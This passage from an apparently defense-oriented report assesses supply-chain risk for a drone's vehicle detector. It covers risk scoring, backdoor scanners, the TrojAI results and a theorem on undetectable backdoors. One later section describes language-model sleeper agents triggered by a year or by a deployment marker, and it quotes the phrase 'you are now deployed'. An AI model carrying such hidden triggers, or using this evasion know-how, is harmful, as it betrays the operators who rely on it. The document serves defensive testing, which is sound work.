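The best entry for the vendor that disclosed nothing is probably "0.5–5%, no evidence from the vendor," and the team should use the upper figure when it chooses tests. Using the upper figure preserves the vendor's incentive to disclose, and noting the lack of evidence makes a commander who reads the entry later less likely to mistake the guess for a finding.

### Objections to scoring

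Critics can fairly say that the numbers in this kind of calculation are made up. A team that writes "3.5 percent" may persuade a general that someone measured that figure. NIST warns that a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigor when assessors bury subjective judgments inside it.

Bryant replies that an estimate of 7 percent is still more useful than "low," because other experts can dispute it and tests can contradict it. He prefers to ask experts for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value, such as 1 to 15 percent. Untrained people usually make these ranges too narrow. According to research he cites, about 85 percent of people learn through training to give ranges that contain the true value about 90 percent of the time.

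Failed tests are better at exposing overestimates when the estimated chance of success is high. If an expert gives an attack a 30 percent chance of success and ten independent attempts all fail, the estimate was probably too high, because a correct estimate would produce that result only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7 to the 10th power). If the estimate was 7 percent, ten failures would be expected 48 percent of the time and would be little evidence against it. These tests don't measure the chance that a real adversary will try the attack. Bryant's reply is therefore strongest for easy attacks that testers can repeat, and weakest for a rare operation by a foreign intelligence service.

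A more technical objection is that people multiply ratings as though they were measurements. One of NIST's scales assigns 0 to "very low," 2 to "low," 5 to "moderate," 8 to "high" and 10 to "very high." Suppose an attack on the labels is moderately likely to happen and moderately likely to succeed, while an attack on the imagery is unlikely to happen but very likely to succeed.

| Scale | Labels: moderate × moderate | Imagery: low × very high | Higher risk |
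|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 25 | 20 | Labels |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 10 | Imagery |

The ranking changes even though the team's opinions haven't. This objection is correct, and a team should stop multiplying such scores. NIST instead provides a sample lookup table, in which both attacks rate "moderate," and explains that the result is a score based on evidence and judgment, not a likelihood in the statistical sense. The table avoids false arithmetic but leaves a tie that the testers must break some other way. If the testers want to multiply, they should estimate actual probabilities.

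Suppliers also have an obvious reason to rate themselves well. When Edwards and colleagues asked companies for security information, some interpreted the questions loosely and others didn't respond. Some refused to sign nondisclosure agreements without a contract or a significant financial incentive, and signing one didn't oblige them to reveal anything. Information from online sources and business reports was sometimes wrong or out of date. The researchers found that good working relationships with suppliers could produce more information than formal requests.

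Friendly suppliers can be wrong too, so a program office should ask at least a few questions whose answers it can check. If a labeling firm says that 5 percent of its labels contain errors and an independent review of 1,000 labels finds errors in 12 percent, the office has reason to doubt the firm's other answers. The government's own risk assessments should be checked in the same way. Under the Army's layered framework, which Swanson describes, program managers assess the risks of their own systems, and managers with deadlines have reasons to underestimate those risks.

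The hardest objection to answer is that attackers respond to defenses, which NIST calls threat shifting. An adversary may wait, choose a less protected target, spend more or change methods, and sophisticated adversaries tend to take the easiest route. ODNI warns that the machine-learning supply chain will become an attractive target if an attacker discovers it is the weakest link.

Suppose one foreign intelligence service has a 20 percent chance of attacking the detector this year and would choose the easiest route. An attack on the labels would succeed 30 percent of the time, and one on the pretrained model 15 percent. The risk of a successful attack is therefore 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent. If better auditing cuts the success rate for labels to 5 percent, the attacker would switch to the pretrained model, and the risk would fall to 3 percent. A team that assumed the attacker would keep targeting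 the labels would wrongly calculate 1 percent.

Auditing the labels still halved the risk despite threat shifting, so it is worthwhile. But threat shifting is a reason to recalculate every stage after fixing one. The chance of an attempt at a neglected stage may be low only while attackers have an easier option.

### Published methods and how researchers checked them

Most published methods for scoring supply chain risk rely on expert judgment. Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, collect it in structured ways because so much data is missing. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) explains that security analysts usually build Bayesian networks by hand because software would need far more records of past incidents to learn the connections. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI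 Misuse* (2025) also uses a Bayesian network, and compares estimates from people with estimates from language models. The two sets of estimates could agree and still both be wrong.

Where records are plentiful, researchers can rely more on data. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) used features of companies' supplier networks to predict data breaches. Its map of the retail sector alone covered 7,970 organizations and 3,156 suppliers. This approach would be hard to apply to label tampering, because companies often have to report stolen customer data, while an altered label may never be discovered.

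Military researchers face the added problem of secrecy. Plevnik and Rupnik (2026), in *Developing DEFCHAIN*, score military supply chains on supplier trust, security in transit and the organization's own cybersecurity. The weight given to each factor changes when risk crosses a set threshold. They checked the model with simulations and by varying its inputs, but not with data from real military supply chains, because that data is classified. Those checks can show that the model behaves sensibly, but not that a supplier with a bad score is more likely to be attacked.

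Edwards and colleagues ran a more practical test on the construction project. They mapped 104 steps and organizations, then bought similar equipment and built a working test system. The manufacturer took quality seriously and made most assemblies itself, but its own additions to a standard communications protocol created weaknesses. A good supplier score would not have revealed them, so the exercise supported using questionnaires to choose what to inspect, but not to replace inspection.

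| Method | Intended use | How its authors checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant | Cyberattacks on weapon systems | An invented drone example; trials on real complex systems are still to come |
| Edwards and colleagues | Supply chains of critical systems | One real project, plus a test system built from similar equipment |
| Kieras and colleagues | Suppliers of connected devices | Invented examples |
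| Plevnik and Rupnik | Military supply chains | Simulations and varied inputs |
| Rizzo and Blackburn | Planning tests, initially vibration tests | They recommend historical data, expert review and new test results |

None of these checks compared predicted risks with actual compromises of training data. A program office could at least start a small record of its own. It could ask the labeling firm what share of deliberate errors its reviewers would catch, then secretly plant errors in 20 batches and remove them before training. If the firm predicted 90 percent and its reviewers caught the errors in only 11 batches, the office would have good reason to raise its estimate of the risk to the labels.

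## Can testing the finished model make up for what was not seen upstream?

Suppose the vendor still won't discuss its training data, and nobody from the program office has met the labeling subcontractor's staff. The office does have the finished vehicle detector and can run it on any image. With good test data, such testing is enough to catch a labeler who labeled armored vehicles as trucks. Testing is much less likely to expose a backdoor, particularly one planted by whoever trained the model.

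### Why a backdoored model can score well

Accuracy tests miss backdoors, as in the stop-sign experiments, because testers don't know the trigger and so don't include it in the test data. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, an article from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians. An attacker could train it to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. If nobody in the test photographs wears the patch, the model will score about as well as a clean one.

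Adding random images to the test set helps only a little. If the trigger is a roof pattern that appears by chance on 1 tile in 100,000, a test set of 20,000 tiles has an 18 percent chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.99999^20,000). If it does, the testers will see one missed truck among perhaps hundreds of ordinary misses.

Testers can also stage scenes, such as trucks with odd markings or vehicles parked in unusual pairs. This is worth doing because it reveals accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones. But 8 colors, 10 shapes, 5 positions and 4 sizes make 1,600 possible roof markings, and a trigger could be something other than a marking.

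### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Researchers have therefore built software that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It is called a scanner here to avoid confusion with the vehicle detector.

Trigger search, or "trigger inversion," starts with a wrong answer and looks for a patch that causes it. The scanner adds a patch to some clean pictures and adjusts it until the model gives that answer for nearly all of them, then repeats this for each possible wrong answer. A large enough patch will fool almost any model, so a patch is suspicious only if it is unusually small.

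A weight inspection scanner calculates statistics about the model's weights, such as their extremes and spread, and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. It doesn't need any pictures.

Testers can also compare the suspect model with another model. For example, they can train several "student" models to imitate the suspect and measure how much the students differ from it. If the suspect has a backdoor, the difference tends to reveal it.

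Input monitoring happens after the model is fielded. One method, STRIP, blends each incoming picture with others. The model's answer changes with the blend unless the picture contains a strong trigger, which keeps forcing the same answer.

| Method | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Usually the weights; some clean images; a lot of computing | Assumes a small, consistent trigger |
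| Weight inspection | The weights; a collection of similar models with known status | Gets worse as models get larger |
| Model comparison | A second model with a different history, or the means to train one | Misses flaws that both models share |
| Input monitoring | The running system; clean images for reference | Can't act until the trigger appears |

Attackers can plan for these methods. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes attacks that researchers designed to evade trigger search.

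### TrojAI

The largest public test of such scanners is IARPA's TrojAI program, which started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. Test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, also called trojans. Research teams practiced on a released set, then sent their scanners to NIST, which ran them on hidden models without network access or human help. The scanners had access to the finished model but not to its training, which is roughly the program office's position.

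The main score, AUC, is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the best trigger search in each round with one statistical method of weight inspection, for the rounds where Reese and colleagues list results.

| Type of model | Best trigger search in each round | One weight-inspection method |
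|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 | — |
| Object detectors | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Text models before large language models | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Game-playing and control agents | 1.00 | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | — |

The object detectors are most similar to the drone's model, and trigger search did well on them. Weight inspection did worse on them and took about 34 hours of computing for the round, compared with 9 to 50 minutes for each of the others.

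A scanner with an AUC of 0.96 may catch more or less than 96 percent of backdoors, depending on how many false alarms the testers will accept. False alarms matter more outside the contest because far fewer than half of real models are likely to have backdoors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vendor models are backdoored, and a scanner flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the clean ones. It will flag 18 backdoored models and 98 clean ones, so a flagged model has only about a 16 percent chance of having a backdoor. A clean result is more useful, since it lowers the chance from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

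Some false alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognize cows, and a scanner can flag that shortcut even though no one planted it. If the vehicle detector relied on runways to recognize armored vehicles, an enemy could avoid detection by parking them elsewhere. The program office should fix such a flaw, but it isn't evidence against the vendor.

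The contest also supplied practice models labeled as backdoored or clean, which a program office would have to create for itself. The two object-detection rounds included 144 and 121 of these models, while the office has one vehicle detector. The office could train dozens of small imitations of its detector, half with backdoors, but results on those might not carry over to the real one. Scanners built for one round of image classifiers often did poorly on another round's, and small changes in how the test teams trained a model could make a scanner less accurate.

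The perfect score on language models is the least reliable number in the table because that round had 12 hidden models, and every backdoor in them worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the test team tried the top four scanners on 12 models with backdoors that worked less often, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. An attacker who gets many chances may accept a backdoor that works half the time. But weaker backdoors aren't always much harder to find. In a round of question-answering models, they lowered the typical scanner's AUC by less than 0.05.

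Repairing a model was harder than flagging it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success they removed by the share of ordinary performance they kept. The best repairs to image classifiers scored above 0.9, but the best to language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that today's large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

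They also ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This is mildly reassuring, though the scanners could have missed some. They advise combining testing with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filtering and monitoring of models in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

### Newer scanners

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the candidate boxes that a detector proposes before it discards most of them. In a clean model, the share of candidates marked "truck" roughly follows the share of trucks in the training data. A backdoor tends to shift those shares, even on images without the trigger. The paper's scanner measures this shift, so it needs the candidate boxes, some clean images and a count of each type of object in the training data,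 but not the model's weights.

It correctly sorted 97 percent of 288 detectors, 27 percentage points better than the best earlier method that the researchers could apply. That figure is somewhat inflated because they set the alarm threshold at the value that worked best on those same models. They also tested only attacks in which the trigger disrupts every object in the scene. The umbrella attack, which changed one person's label, might shift the candidate boxes much less.

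The counts are also a problem for the vehicle detector, because if a labeler has marked armored vehicles as trucks, the official truck count includes those false labels. The testers should estimate the counts from tiles that another firm has labeled.

Research on language models matters to this program if the labeling firm uses AI agents to draw or check boxes. Here too, results depend on the trigger. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older search methods recovered a one-token trigger in some setups but not others, and they fell furthest behind the best new method on the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously." *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt opens with a deployment marker. The search ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could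 use them to decide where to look next.

Other triggers are ordinary facts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but turn harmful when the prompt mentions a certain year. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a method that instead monitors a model's answers during use. It reports 92.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors. The test used one backdoored model, and trials on more models and more than 1,000 responses are still to come.

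### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detecting a backdoor in a finished model is sometimes impossible in practice, even with a better scanner. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input very slightly.

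Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h*′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

|Pr[*T*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, the test raises an alarm about equally often for both. "Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't explode as the problem grows.

| What the company can backdoor | What the tester can examine | What the proof assumes |
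|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Models built on "random Fourier features" | The weights and the training data | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Simple networks with one hidden layer and random features | The weights and the training data | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

The backdoor that works for any classifier relies on a digital signature, like the one on a signed email. The company adds a check for whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank outsources its loan model, and the dishonest company tells paying customers which last digits to put in the loan amount. Without the signing key, the bank could try inputs for centuries and not find one that triggers the backdoor. For the two simpler kinds of model, the company follows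 the normal training procedure on the same data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The theorem doesn't show that most backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's scanners found many. For a large vision model like the drone's, the theorem applies only to testers who can't inspect the weights, although Choudhary and colleagues' later proof extends the problem to those who can. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the exact digital input. Someone painting a truck lacks that control, and haze, distance and camera noise would probably destroy a signature made of tiny details. An intruder inside the drone's software could add the signature to the image, but might find it easier to delete the model's detection boxes.

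The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training, so it is a reason to worry about the vendor and the prime contractor, not the labeling firm. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains the difference. If the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through labels, training is itself a way to learn that rule from examples. An investigator who has the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such an investigator.

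This doesn't help anyone notice the backdoor, since the investigator needs examples with the trigger. The program office will probably have none until the drone has missed some vehicles, so the office should keep the footage from every flight to let investigators look for what the misses have in common.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. A customer can add random noise to each input, which may drown out the attacker's small change. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the change can be, and too much noise also ruins ordinary answers. A customer can also make the company prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. That suits a customer who is only renting computers, but it is much harder to apply when the customer is buying the company's expertise.

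### Test labels from a different source

Testing the model against independently produced labels is a cheaper defense that works well against plain mislabeling. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone has corrupted the training labels, and the test would catch 80 percent of such cases. The chance of undetected corruption is then 5% × 20%, or 1 percent. If the same firm labeled both the training and test data, and whoever corrupted one set also corrupted the other, the test could catch nothing, and the chance would remain 5 percent.

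Most cases fall in between. Let *s* be the chance that the test labels are also bad when the training labels are. Then the chance that a compromise escapes is

5% × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 20%].

In the earlier example of a manager who might work for an attacker, *s* was 71 percent. That gives 3.8 percent, so the test would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

Having a second firm label the test images helps only if it doesn't share a subcontractor or a labeling model with the first. At least some of the test images should come from different flights than the training images, or a decoy that fooled the first set of labelers may also fool the second. The prime contractor shouldn't have the test set, because it may tune its detector to those images, even without meaning any harm. TrojAI's scanners likewise often scored better on practice models than on hidden ones.

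Published prices for relabeling military imagery are hard to find, but wages give a rough estimate. Relabeling 20,000 test tiles at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours. At the $18 to $24 an hour in the labeling advertisements described earlier, wages would come to $3,000 to $4,000, not counting management, secure rooms and profit. Even ten times that amount would be a small expense for a weapons program.

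The 80 percent in this example applies to mislabeling that shows up in ordinary scenes, not to backdoors.

### Dividing twenty days of testing

A test team with limited time can use the threat model's estimates to decide what to do first. Suppose the team has 20 working days and uses the upper figures from the earlier ranges, a 10 percent chance of compromised labels and a 5 percent chance of a compromised pretrained model. The days and catch rates below are invented.

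| Test | Days | Chance of the compromise | Share the test would catch | Chance of finding one, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a second firm relabel the test set and a sample of training tiles | 5 | 10% | 80% | 1.6 points |
| Search the finished detector for triggers | 4 | 5% | 50% | 0.6 points |
| Retrain from another vendor's model and compare | 8 | 5% | 40% | 0.25 points |

The team should start with relabeling. If an audit had already put the label risk at 1 percent, the value of relabeling would drop to 0.16 points per day and the trigger search would come first. The team should recalculate after each test. For example, if the trigger search finds nothing, the chance of a compromised pretrained model falls to about 2.6 percent, and the value of retraining falls to about half the figure in the table.

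These rankings assume that every compromise is equally harmful and every estimate equally reliable. If the vendor has provided no evidence, spending a few days probing its model may be worthwhile just to replace a guess with a test result.

Retraining is more informative if the team changes one thing at a time. Training a second detector from another vendor's model on the same tiles and labels can expose a problem in the first vendor's model. It can't rule out a problem in the labels, because both detectors were trained on them. To check the labels, the team needs to train a detector from the original starting model on the second firm's labels. Relabeling a million tiles at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, so the team would probably relabel a smaller set and, for comparison, train another detector on the original labels for those same tiles.

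Two detectors that no one has tampered with will still give different results for some blurry vehicles, so reviewers should look for a pattern, such as one detector repeatedly missing trucks with the same marking. They are more likely to find it in footage from the field than in the test set. After each flight, a computer on the ground could run both detectors on the recording and show an analyst every vehicle that only one of them found. Because this check happens after the flight, it won't prevent the first miss, but it could help prevent later ones.

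The team should run its scans on the exact version that will fly, since fine-tuning and compression can both activate a hidden backdoor.

### Who could do this work

Few program offices are likely to employ people who can run a trigger search. TrojAI's test teams came from NIST, Sandia, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Only the last two are obvious places for a defense program to look first for help, because the Defense Department funds the institute's operation and the Johns Hopkins laboratory already does research for the military. Equipment is less of an obstacle, since NIST ran the contest's scanners on a single server with six graphics processors, later replaced by four faster ones.

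The Army planned to build some of this ability itself through Project Linchpin. In fall 2023, the Army gave Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat contracts worth up to $2 million combined to develop tools for vetting AI, according to Breaking Defense. It is unclear what will happen to those tools as Linchpin becomes part of the Army's new command network.

Outside experts with security clearances can work with the classified imagery, but they usually also need the model's weights to search for triggers, and they need the candidate boxes and training counts to use Wang and colleagues' method. The program office should list all of these in the prime contract.
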